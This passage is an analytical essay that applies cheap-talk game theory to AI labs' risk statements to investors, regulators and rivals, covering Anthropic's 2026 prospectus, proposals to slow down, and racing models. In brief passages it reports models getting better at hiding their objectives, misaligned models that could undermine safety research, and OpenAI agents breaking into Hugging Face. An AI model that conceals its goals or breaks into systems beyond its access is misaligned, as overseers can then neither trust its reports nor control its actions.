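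Suppose the first audience is investors, and v is −2 when the risk is high and 3 when it is low. If the lab spoke only to investors, it would always say that the risk is low. The second audience is regulators, and w is 4 when the risk is high and −1 when it is low. The lab would always tell regulators in private that the risk is high, perhaps because strict rules would burden its rivals. Neither audience could learn anything from a private statement.

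In public, the lab has to tell investors and regulators the same thing. If the risk is high, telling the truth loses it 2 with investors and gains it 4 with regulators, for a total of 2. If the risk is low, the truth gains it 3 with investors and loses it 1 with regulators, also a total of 2. A lie that both audiences believed would get it 0, so the lab tells the truth and both can believe it. In general, public honesty is an equilibrium if the total, v + w, is zero or more in each state. Private honesty with one audience requires the lab's payoff from telling that audience the truth to be zero or more in each state.

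The public statement is honest in this example because the lab cares more about regulators when the risk is high and more about investors when it is low. If the two audiences only tempted the lab to lie in opposite directions, the statement might not be honest. Suppose that, whatever the true risk, convincing investors that it is low were worth 3 to the lab and convincing regulators that it is high were worth 2. The numbers would then be (−3, 3) for investors and (2, −2) for regulators, with sums of −1 and 1, so the lab would always say that the risk is low.

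A different lab might fear regulation but want to compare notes with its rivals. It gains 1 when rivals know the truth, whether the risk is high or low, because both sides want to avoid the same accidents. When regulators know the truth, it loses 3 if the risk is high and gains 2 if the risk is low. The lab can be honest with its rivals in private. A public statement reaches both audiences, so the lab's totals are −2 for a high risk and 3 for a low one. It would therefore call a high risk low, and neither audience would learn anything. If informing its rivals of a high risk were worth 4 instead of 1, the totals would be 1 and 3, so the lab would tell the truth in public and regulators would learn it too.

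The table gives an example of each of the five cases that Farrell and Gibbons distinguish. The first number in each pair applies when the risk is high, and the second when it is low.

| Case | First audience | Second audience | Sums | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | Both | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 4, 1 | −3, 2 | 1, 3 | First only | Yes |
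| Mutual discipline | −2, 3 | 4, −1 | 2, 2 | Neither | Yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, 2 | −2, 3 | First only | No |
| No communication | −2, 3 | −3, 2 | −5, 5 | Neither | No |

A lab that can be honest with each audience in private can always be honest in public, because a lie that gains it nothing with either audience gains it nothing in total. Farrell and Gibbons describe a possible case of mutual discipline, in which a company wants to look rich to bond raters and poor to a trade union, so neither audience alone could trust it but both might trust a public statement. For subversion, where a second audience prevents honesty that would be possible in private, they suggest treaty negotiations, in which public statements might be only posturing. The same reasoning gives labs a legitimate motive for discussing dangers with one another in private, although outsiders can't check what they discuss.

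The model also implies that the credibility of a lab's public warnings depends partly on how investors react to them. Some critics call such warnings marketing, saying that alarm attracts investors and also brings a lab favourable rules. If so, the lab has a reason to exaggerate to both audiences, and a public warning is no more credible than a private one. If alarm instead frightens investors while helping the lab with regulators, a public warning can be credible even though neither audience could trust a private one.

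### When the lab would rather stay vague

A lab that could be honest in public may still prefer to be vague. In the mutual discipline example, suppose that, without information, investors would buy shares as if the risk were low, while regulators would impose rules as if it were high. If the lab says nothing informative and the risk is high, it gets 4 from regulators and avoids losing 2 with investors. If the risk is low, it gets 3 from investors and avoids losing 1 with regulators. Honesty would get it only 2 whether the risk is high or low.

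Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If both would stay in the hope of getting it, and the boss wants to keep both, the boss should reveal nothing. In their model, a speaker with a single audience never does better by revealing nothing, because if the audience believes the speaker, the speaker can always choose a message that leads to the action the audience would have taken without one.

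The lab's preference for vagueness depends on what each audience initially believes. If regulators would also have acted as if the risk were low, the lab's payoff from silence would be 0 when the risk is high and 2 when it is low, so it would do at least as well by telling the truth. Both audiences always do better when the lab tells the truth.

### Students with two listeners

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010), Battaglini and Makarov tested the five cases on 48 Princeton students. The sender saw whether the state was heads or tails and sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". The sender had one listener for 18 rounds and two listeners, who received the same message, for another 20. The students knew the payoffs and changed partners and roles at random. Each two-listener game combined two of the one-listener games, so Battaglini and Makarov could measure the effect of adding a second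 listener.

With one listener and no conflict of interest, senders told the truth 97% of the time and listeners believed them equally often. With a conflict, the only equilibrium was babbling, in which both figures should be 50%. Senders told the truth 60% of the time and listeners believed them 69% of the time. The earlier experiments also found more honesty and trust than the theory predicts.

The results with two listeners are below. A listener "believed" the message if they chose the action that would have been best had it been true.

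| Case | Sender told the truth: predicted / actual | First listener believed: predicted / actual | Second listener believed: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 100% / 92% | 100% / 97% | 100% / 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 100% / 94% | 100% / 95% | 100% / 92% |
| Subversion | 50% / 80% | 50% / 22% | 50% / 69% |
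| No communication | 50% / 56% | 50% / 55% | 50% / 70% |

The mutual discipline game had the same structure as the example with investors and regulators. In private, senders told the truth to one listener 43% of the time and to the other 63%. When both listened, senders told the truth 94% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov compared each two-listener game with each of the corresponding one-listener games. Senders' honesty changed, or stayed the same, as the theory predicted in all ten comparisons, and listeners' trust did so in eight.

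Listeners did worst under one-sided discipline. The sender gained 25 points when the first listener acted on the truth and lost 15 when the second did, so the second listener should have believed the message, but 83% of the time acted as if it were false. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these players considered only their own conflict with the sender. Under subversion, first listeners usually acted as if the message were false, even though it was true 80% of the time, perhaps because they overestimated the chance that the second listener's presence would make the sender lie.

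A regulator could make the same mistake if it considered only its own conflict with a lab, and so dismissed a statement that the presence of investors had made credible. The students' errors shrank with practice, and fastest in the games where the errors were largest. But the students had a table showing the sender's gains and losses, whereas a regulator has to guess what a lab stands to gain from each audience.

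### How frank Anthropic's prospectus is

Anthropic's share sale shows what one lab told several audiences within a few months. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. Reporters saw a draft in September. The company made its filing public on October 26, which let journalists, regulators and rivals read what it told investors.

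The filing has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks. When SpaceX, the parent company of the AI developer xAI, went public in June, risks took up roughly 38 pages of its 277-page filing, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but confidentially, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), so outsiders can't yet make the same comparison. Page counts are weak evidence of frankness. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

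Several reporters nevertheless found the contents unusually frank. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls them "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company about to go public. Anthropic acknowledges that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization". It says its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warns that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, which they increasingly carry out. A company that only wanted its product to look powerful would have little reason to volunteer doubts about its own safety work.

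Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, read the same filing and concluded that Anthropic downplays the danger "quite a lot". He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a mundane problem. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

Both readings can be right, because Nolan compares the filing with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful to a reader who already knew that Anthropic's leaders worried about catastrophe, because it may show how the company changes its emphasis for investors.

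Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, raises a different objection, that Anthropic describes each harm as a possible loss to itself. For example, the company warns that its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. According to Boston 25 News, the consequences it lists are safety incidents, regulatory intervention, damage to its reputation and harm to its business. The public therefore can't learn from the filing how much Anthropic thinks everyone else could lose, though this doesn't show that Anthropic is indifferent to other people, because a prospectus is meant to describe risks to the company. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of AI harms with Oxfam, wants the company to publish a second document on what others could lose.

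### Extinction, safety spending and slowing down

Anthropic's leaders have been more specific outside the filing. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. His September forecast about AI agents taking over the internet included a date. The filing's sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" has neither a probability nor a date, so a person who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 25% could both sign it.

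The filing's remark about concern within the organisation is also milder than what Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote in September. According to The State of AI, he said that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The same article argued that Anthropic had unusually little to lose by talking about existential risk, because doing so set it apart from its competitors. The prospectus would be a harder test, since the company's officers and directors have to sign it.

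Milder wording in a document that investors can sue over is only weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders exaggerate the risk in public. Lawyers would probably have removed a probability of extinction even if Amodei sincerely believed it, because nobody could substantiate the number.

According to Chakravorti, Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If so, making those statements could cost the company money, but this does little to make them credible. A plaintiff needs a harm to sue over, so the cost falls mainly on a lab whose warnings turn out to be right, which may discourage honest warnings more than exaggerated ones.

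The September draft gave investors no figure for safety spending. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", described the returns as unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, talent and safety. Outside the filing, the company had reported that safety took up roughly 6% of its research computing during one week in July. Readers can't tell how typical that week was, or what Anthropic counts as safety work.

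The phrase "limited funds" may surprise readers of Mowshowitz's analysis, which puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion at the end of June. But TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that the company has committed roughly $900 billion to chips, data centres and other infrastructure over the coming decades, so it can have that much cash and still have to choose how to spend it. Investors don't learn how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and Mowshowitz thinks it understates its willingness to do so.

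The contrast is greatest on whether to slow down. Ten days after Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The Swedish business site Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* quotes the company's explanation that the call for a slower pace concerned models able to automate AI research fully, not today's models. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a steady stream of overlapping releases is a natural part of working at the frontier.

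That explanation doesn't quite remove the tension. As Mowshowitz reads the final filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors thus learn that Anthropic's business depends on approaching the kind of system that Amodei wants the industry to approach slowly. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

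These positions are consistent, as Gan's model of the race showed. But a reader of the essay might expect the company to hold back, while a reader of the filing would expect it to keep going. The filing is the better guide to what Anthropic will do alone.

Anthropic's statements about regulation differ in a similar way. When it released Opus 5.5, it said that current safeguards would not be enough for models that automate AI research and that policymakers needed to play a larger role. In the filing, Boston 25 News reports, it tells investors that an accident at any AI company could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". These positions are consistent, since a company can want carefully planned rules and fear hasty ones. But they suggest that Anthropic expects to gain from some kinds of alarm among regulators and lose from others, which a single value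 of w can't represent.

### How investors reacted

Dagens PS reports that AI shares fell sharply after Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. If alarm attracted investors, as the marketing argument holds, the shares should have risen. Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of slower growth rather than the danger itself. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that investors' more immediate concern was what misbehaving models meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. Either way, the fall suggests that at least some of a lab's warnings hurt its standing with investors, which is the condition for regulators to give public warnings more credit.

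The prospectus did not deter investors. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* describes the offering as the largest on record, and the shares closed their first day of trading, November 19, about 17% above the offer price. Prospective buyers had lowered their estimates of the company's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, after a company briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares.

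Strong demand doesn't show that investors thought the warnings were empty. Investors had already heard most of these warnings, so the filing may have told them little new. And since financial losses would not matter after human extinction, investors' willingness to buy is poor evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

The listing has made investors a permanent audience for what Anthropic's leaders say. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amodei and his six co-founders each planned to sell about $260 million of shares and keep stakes worth more than $18 billion at the top of the initial price range. If alarm lowers the share price, Anthropic's leaders now have a larger and more visible reason to avoid causing it, so any warning they still give would deserve more attention and their reassurances would deserve less.

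OpenAI has so far kept more of its communication with investors private. Altman said the company had delayed its listing to address safety concerns, according to Business Today. Outsiders can see the delay but can't verify the reason for it, and the fall in AI shares gave OpenAI another motive to wait. The Paypers cites two people who told Reuters in October that OpenAI was moving quickly to secure money from investors before Anthropic listed. One of them said OpenAI was telling investors that its growth had accelerated and that it expected annualised revenue to rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of 2026. The public message about safety and the private one about growth may both be true, though each is what its audience would want to hear. Investors will be able to compare the revenue forecast with the result.

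## Rival labs that agree, disagree and warn one another

A regulator usually hears from more than one lab. A second lab that has seen the same evidence could expose an exaggeration by the first, but whether it does depends on its own interests. Labs also listen to one another, and a lab that warns of danger or promises to slow down may be trying to change what its rivals do.

### Two labs with the same evidence

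*A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies a decision-maker with two advisers who both know the exact state of the world. The first adviser speaks, the second speaks after hearing the first, and the decision-maker then acts.

If both advisers are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better for the decision-maker than consulting only the less biased one. With one lab at b = 0.05 and another at b = 0.10, the regulator can remove at most 81% of its uncertainty, the same as if it listened only to the first lab. The second lab could correct the first one's exaggeration, but it also wants a stricter response than the evidence warrants, so it prefers to leave a moderate exaggeration uncorrected.

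A second lab helps the regulator when its bias runs in the opposite direction. Suppose a strict lab has a bias of 0.2 and a lax lab has a bias of −0.2, so either alone could remove only 27% of the regulator's uncertainty. The strict lab speaks first. It says "low" if the evidence warrants less than 0.4, "high" if it warrants more than 0.6, and gives the exact figure otherwise. Unless the lax lab objects, the regulator chooses 0.2 after "low", 0.8 after "high", and the exact figure when given one. If the lax lab objects, the regulator subtracts 0.4 from an exact figure and chooses 0 after "high".

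When the evidence warrants 0.5, the strict lab would like 0.7 and the lax lab 0.3. If the strict lab honestly says "0.5", the lax lab can accept 0.5 or object and get 0.1. Both are 0.2 away from its ideal, so it has no reason to object. If the strict lab says "0.55" instead, the lax lab objects, because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.55 is. The strict lab gets 0.15, so it does better by being honest. Neither lab gains by departing from this pattern at any other level of evidence, and the regulator removes 87% of its uncertainty. The lax lab never objects, because the possibility of an objection is enough to keep the strict lab honest.

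Krishna and Morgan prove more generally that advisers with opposite biases help, provided the biases are not too extreme. If each adviser speaks only once, they never reveal everything in equilibrium, but they can if there is a further round for rebuttal.

Two labs with the same bias can also keep each other honest if the regulator questions them separately and adopts the lower of their two figures. If one lab is honest, the other changes nothing by raising its figure and gets a laxer response than honesty would bring by lowering it, so both can be honest. But if the labs agree beforehand to add 0.05 each, the lower figure rises by 0.05. If that is the size of their bias, both get what they want and neither has a reason to break the agreement.

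The example with opposite biases also helps in judging one lab's denial of another's warning. In that example, an objection would mean that the strict lab had exaggerated, but only because the regulator knows how lax the other lab is. If the lax lab's bias were −0.3 instead of −0.2, it would want 0.2 when the evidence warrants 0.5, and would object even to an honest "0.5". A denial is therefore evidence against a warning only if the lab making the denial would not have disputed a true warning. A rival's silence can be more informative. If a company that would lose from strict rules has seen the same evidence and doesn't dispute a warning, the regulator has more reason to believe the warning.

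Some disagreements between labs are about who should make decisions, not about how dangerous AI is. In June 2026, the same week Anthropic proposed a conditional pause, OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's argument neither supports nor weakens Anthropic's account of the risk.

### Two labs and two risks

When there is more than one risk, two labs can sometimes reveal everything they know, however biased they are. Marco Battaglini proved this in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002). Suppose two labs know how much biological and cyber risk a new kind of model poses. Lab A wants a response 0.3 stricter than the evidence warrants on both risks. Lab B wants a response 0.3 stricter on biology and 0.3 laxer on cyber.

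The regulator asks Lab A only for the gap between the two risks and Lab B only for their sum. Lab A wants stricter responses to both risks, but misstating the gap would make one response stricter and the other laxer by the same amount. Lab B wants the responses to move in opposite directions, but misstating the sum would move both the same way. Neither lab gains from lying, so both tell the truth. If Lab A reports that the biology risk is 0.4 higher than the cyber risk and Lab B reports a sum of 1.2, the regulator knows that biology is at 0.8 and cyber at 0.4.

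Battaglini requires that the two biases not lie along the same line. If Lab B also wanted both responses stricter, or both laxer, by equal amounts, both labs would be honest about the gap but not about the sum.

His proof also assumes that the risks have no upper or lower limit. If they are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, a false report from one lab may be incompatible with a true report from the other. For example, a gap of 0.5 and a sum of 1.8 would put biology at 1.15. The regulator would know that one lab had lied but not which one. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed in 2008 that full revelation can fail in such cases.

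The two labs could also agree to mislead the regulator. If Lab A added 0.3 to the gap and Lab B added 0.3 to the sum, they would overstate biology by 0.3, and both would gain. But each would gain more by telling the truth while the other lied, so they would need some way to hold each other to the deal.

### Different evidence and joint statements

These models assume that both labs have the same evidence. If each lab has its own evidence, a second lab can be useful even when it is biased in the same direction as the first. Suppose the right response is the average of two figures, one from each lab's private tests, and both labs have a bias of 0.05. Each figure counts for only half, so a lab has to overstate its own by 0.10 to move the response by 0.05. It is therefore as vague about its figure as a lone lab with a bias of 0.10 would be. Hearing from one lab removes just under a third of the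 regulator's uncertainty about the average, and hearing from both removes 63%.

The benefit doesn't keep growing with the number of labs. If five labs each had a fifth of the evidence, each would have to overstate its figure by 0.25 to move the response by 0.05, and at that point their statements would convey no information.

A joint warning from several labs is weaker evidence than separate warnings from the same number of labs. In the marketing example, one warning raised the listener's estimate that the danger is serious from 20% to 53%. A second warning from an equally reliable lab would raise it to 84% if that lab judged independent evidence, but would leave it at 53% if the lab signed because the first one did.

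Readers of a shared text also can't tell how far the signatories' evidence differs. Each signature shows only that the signatory found the text acceptable, and rivals with different evidence can most easily agree on a mild text. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories had inside knowledge of different companies, so together they may have known a great deal, but a sentence that all of them could sign conveys little of it. Readers also can't infer much from the number of signatures unless they know how many people refused to sign.

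The statement's request is more specific than its warning. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, because each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Whether the companies could relieve that pressure by talking to one another depends on what each would gain by racing.

### Promises to slow down

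Suppose a lab and its rival each decide whether to slow down or race. In each cell, the left number is the lab's payoff and the right number is the rival's.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each lab does best by matching the other, so both slowing and both racing are equilibria. A lab should slow only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to slow as well. The promise "I will slow" is self-committing here, because a lab that expects its rival to believe the promise and slow gets a payoff of 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it.

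Robert Aumann objected in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that such a promise still proves little. Each lab wants the other to slow, whether or not it slows itself. If its rival slows instead of racing, a lab that slows gets 4 instead of 0, and a lab that races gets 3 instead of 2. A lab that intends to race because it doubts its rival would therefore make the same promise. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing but not self-signalling.

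People often cooperate after such promises anyway. Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) and found that messages usually led players to the better outcome if the speaker sent them before choosing an action. They did so less often if the speaker had already chosen.

If the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is better whatever the rival does. A lab that races gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival slows, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both labs therefore race and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if both slowed. Promises to slow are useless, because each lab would break its own even if it were certain the other would keep its word. A penalty of more than 1 for racing alone would make promises useful again.

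Outsiders can't easily tell which of these games the labs are playing, because in both a lab would truthfully say that it prefers a general slowdown to a general race.

### When labs do not know each other's motives

A lab may not know how much its rival would gain by racing. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström studied this problem in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, two sides that would both prefer to avoid an arms race can end up in one because each sees a small chance that the other is determined to arm.

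The following example has the same structure, with two labs in place of armed states. Each lab gets a payoff of 4 if both slow down and 0 if it slows down alone, but labs differ in what they get from racing.

| Kind of lab | Share of labs | Both race | Races alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 55% | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Nervous | 40% | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Determined | 5% | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Determined labs always race, and 5% of rivals are determined. A nervous lab therefore averages at most 3.8 by slowing but nearly 3.9 by racing, so it races too. A calm lab then faces a 45% chance that its rival will race. It averages 2.2 by slowing and about 2.6 by racing, so it also races. Every lab races, although 95% of them would slow if they were sure that their rival would.

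Before acting, each lab now announces either "we want to slow down" or "we are ready to race". Calm labs and determined labs make the first announcement, and nervous labs make the second. If the announcements match, calm and nervous labs slow down, but determined labs race. If the announcements differ, both labs race.

No lab gains by switching to the other announcement. A nervous lab loses little in a race but a lot by slowing alone. Its average payoff is 3.88 if it says that it is ready to race, and at most 3.86 if it poses as a calm lab. When two labs both say that they are ready to race, they can safely slow, because a determined lab would have said that it wanted to slow. A calm lab's average payoff is 3.2 if it says that it wants to slow and 3.1 if it poses as nervous. Both labs slow in 46% of pairings, compared with none when they can't talk.

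Nervous labs make a different announcement, so a calm lab that hears the friendly one faces only an 8% chance that its rival will race, even though determined labs make the friendly announcement too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk can make an arms race very unlikely if determined types are rare enough. However, this requires both sides to interpret the announcements in the same way. As in every cheap-talk game, there is also an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the announcements.

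### Warnings between rivals

A lab can also try to get its rival to slow down by warning it of danger. Suppose that if either lab races, both lose a further D on average because of the risk of catastrophe. In the first racing game, a lab slows if it thinks the probability that its rival will slow is at least 2/(3+D). This threshold is 67% when D is 0, and falls to 33% if a warning convinces both labs that D is 3. In the second game, where a lab that races alone gets 5, the same warning lowers the threshold to 50%. Without the warning, a lab would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

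*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the bleaker conclusion that a greater danger doesn't deter the race. A catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to go first. In the game above, this is true if the rival will race anyway, since the lab then gets 2−D by racing and −D by slowing, but not if both labs can prevent the catastrophe by slowing. Tan models a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default and second place is worth almost nothing. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar assumption about China in September 2026 when he said "We can't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If he is right about China, even a fully credible warning gives the American labs little reason to slow.

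A lab also has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because it gains when its rival slows down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines this problem. In the model, two competing labs each have a private system for detecting an approaching danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

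The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state even after conditions have changed. Labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold for the risk that would make them act. Even compelling warnings then fail to get them to act together on safety.

The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a dangerous system sets off each of five independent tests 60% of the time, a safe one does so 10% of the time, and the rival thinks the system is 20% likely to be dangerous. An alarm from a test that the rival chose in advance raises its estimate to 60%. If the rival knows that the lab ran all five tests and showed it only an alarming result, its estimate rises to just 38%, even though the result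 is genuine, because a safe system would set off at least one of the five tests 41% of the time.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. Labs doing similar work can therefore warn one another most easily. This may be somewhat reassuring, since they are also the most likely to encounter the same danger. But a lab that is far ahead will find it hard to convince the others of what it has seen.

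### Trust and transparency

A lab can also show its rivals that it has slowed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose technology becomes more dangerous as it advances. Each decides when to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, a firm is willing to stop first because its rival will see this and stop too.

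Delay and distrust can prevent this. In one version, a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped, and fears the rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an extremely dangerous race, in which disaster strikes after one period on average. If news of a stop takes two periods on average to arrive, their formulas give the following values, in multiples of current profits per period.

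| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 10 |
| The firm races until it learns that its rival has stopped | 5.5 |
| The firm stops first and a rational rival follows | 3.2 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.7 |

The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. Below about 9%, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms stop immediately in one equilibrium and race to disaster in another. Above 17%, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, and the chance that two rational firms never stop shrinks quickly as this probability rises. These thresholds are low because the race in this example is so deadly, and they would be higher in a less dangerous race.

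Faster news doesn't always help. It makes stopping first more attractive, since a rational rival will follow sooner, but it also reduces the loss from racing until the other firm has stopped. If each firm thinks its rival is about 8% likely to be rational, the equilibrium in which both stop at once disappears when the average delay falls below about 2.3 periods. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore make matters worse for firms that barely trust each other.

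The firms in this model act but make no statements. A statement could help by making each firm more confident that the other is rational, but a firm that never meant to stop would also claim to be rational. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the model in his newsletter *Import AI 468* and concludes that labs need ways to share information about their progress and to verify that it is true.

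In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. They compare two possible equilibria, racing and pacing. In pacing, the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is small and only pacing when it is large, but either can occur in between. In that middle range, labs might slow down simply because each expects the others to, so public statements could matter most there. A credible warning that the danger is greater than the labs had thought could also move them from one range to another.

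### The exchange of September 2026

Lab leaders had been making conditional offers for months. When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause that all his competitors joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In June, Anthropic supported a pause on condition that several well-resourced frontier labs in different countries "agree to stop under the same conditions", Fortune (2026) reported. It also conceded that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

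A lab could make such an offer in either racing game. If the payoff from racing alone is 3, a lab that says "we would slow if the others did" means it, but if the payoff is 5, the lab would say the same and then race. The second game fits how Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, sees Anthropic. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he says he doesn't think the June proposal was a genuine call to slow down, and he says Amodei wants to continue at full speed. The offer alone can't show whether he is right, because Anthropic has to act on it only if the others agree.

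In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. His other two steps, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress and then worldwide coordination, depend on others. He said some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. The Indian Express reported that he also insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, which makes the necessary cooperation harder to secure.

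The replies were friendly, but most committed nobody to slowing down. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks and would also adopt evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis also voiced support.

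These endorsements add little evidence that the danger is great. The men who gave them had already heard Amodei, and each leads a lab that would gain if its rivals slowed, so Krishna and Morgan's result about advisers with the same bias applies at least roughly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had given a better second opinion a few days earlier, when he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wrote this before Amodei's essay, had access to a different company's evidence, and included his own employer in the criticism.

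The endorsements are more useful as a guide to what the labs might do together. If the labs are in the first racing game, each needs to be fairly sure that the others will slow before it does so itself. Public support for slowing from four leaders makes that confidence more likely. But Aumann's objection implies that a lab that privately doubted the others would have made the same statement.

Musk's later comment shows that the leaders may not have been agreeing to the same thing. He said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, withholding capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain, because the longer a lab's new capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rivals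 respond and the greater its temptation to race in secret.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model over safety and security concerns. A company may oppose a common limit for commercial reasons, so his dissent doesn't show that the danger is small. A lab that is behind might want time to catch up, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. But the delay he described didn't depend on what rivals did, whereas the leaders who called for a slowdown mostly offered to slow if others did. Outsiders could see that Meta's model was late, though they couldn't verify the reason.

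OpenAI had also acted without waiting for its rivals. According to Axios, it paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. This shows that a lab will sometimes stop work unilaterally, at least after its own accident, but not that it would slow down because a rival had done so. Axios also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits. If he is right, OpenAI was more willing to accept outside scrutiny it could later end than scrutiny required by law.

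By November, the evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and the White House Accord had recommended similar steps to other companies. In his second essay, Amodei turned the conditional part of the plan into a proposal for legislation, calling for laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although in January he had said he would prefer a pause if everyone joined. The two statements are compatible if he was ruling out a pause that authoritarian states would ignore, but rivals are left less sure what Anthropic would do if they accepted its June offer.

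Neither essay commits Anthropic to a general slowdown on its own, and the company told investors that it would slow only if the whole industry did. Gan's model of the race suggests how much an industry-wide agreement might slow it. In the model, three racing labs get through the period of rapid takeoff in 18 months, and a common rule limiting how much of their computing power they devote to research would stretch that to 69 months. If only one lab holds back, the others race as hard as before, because each still gains as much by speeding up.

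## What a track record can and cannot show

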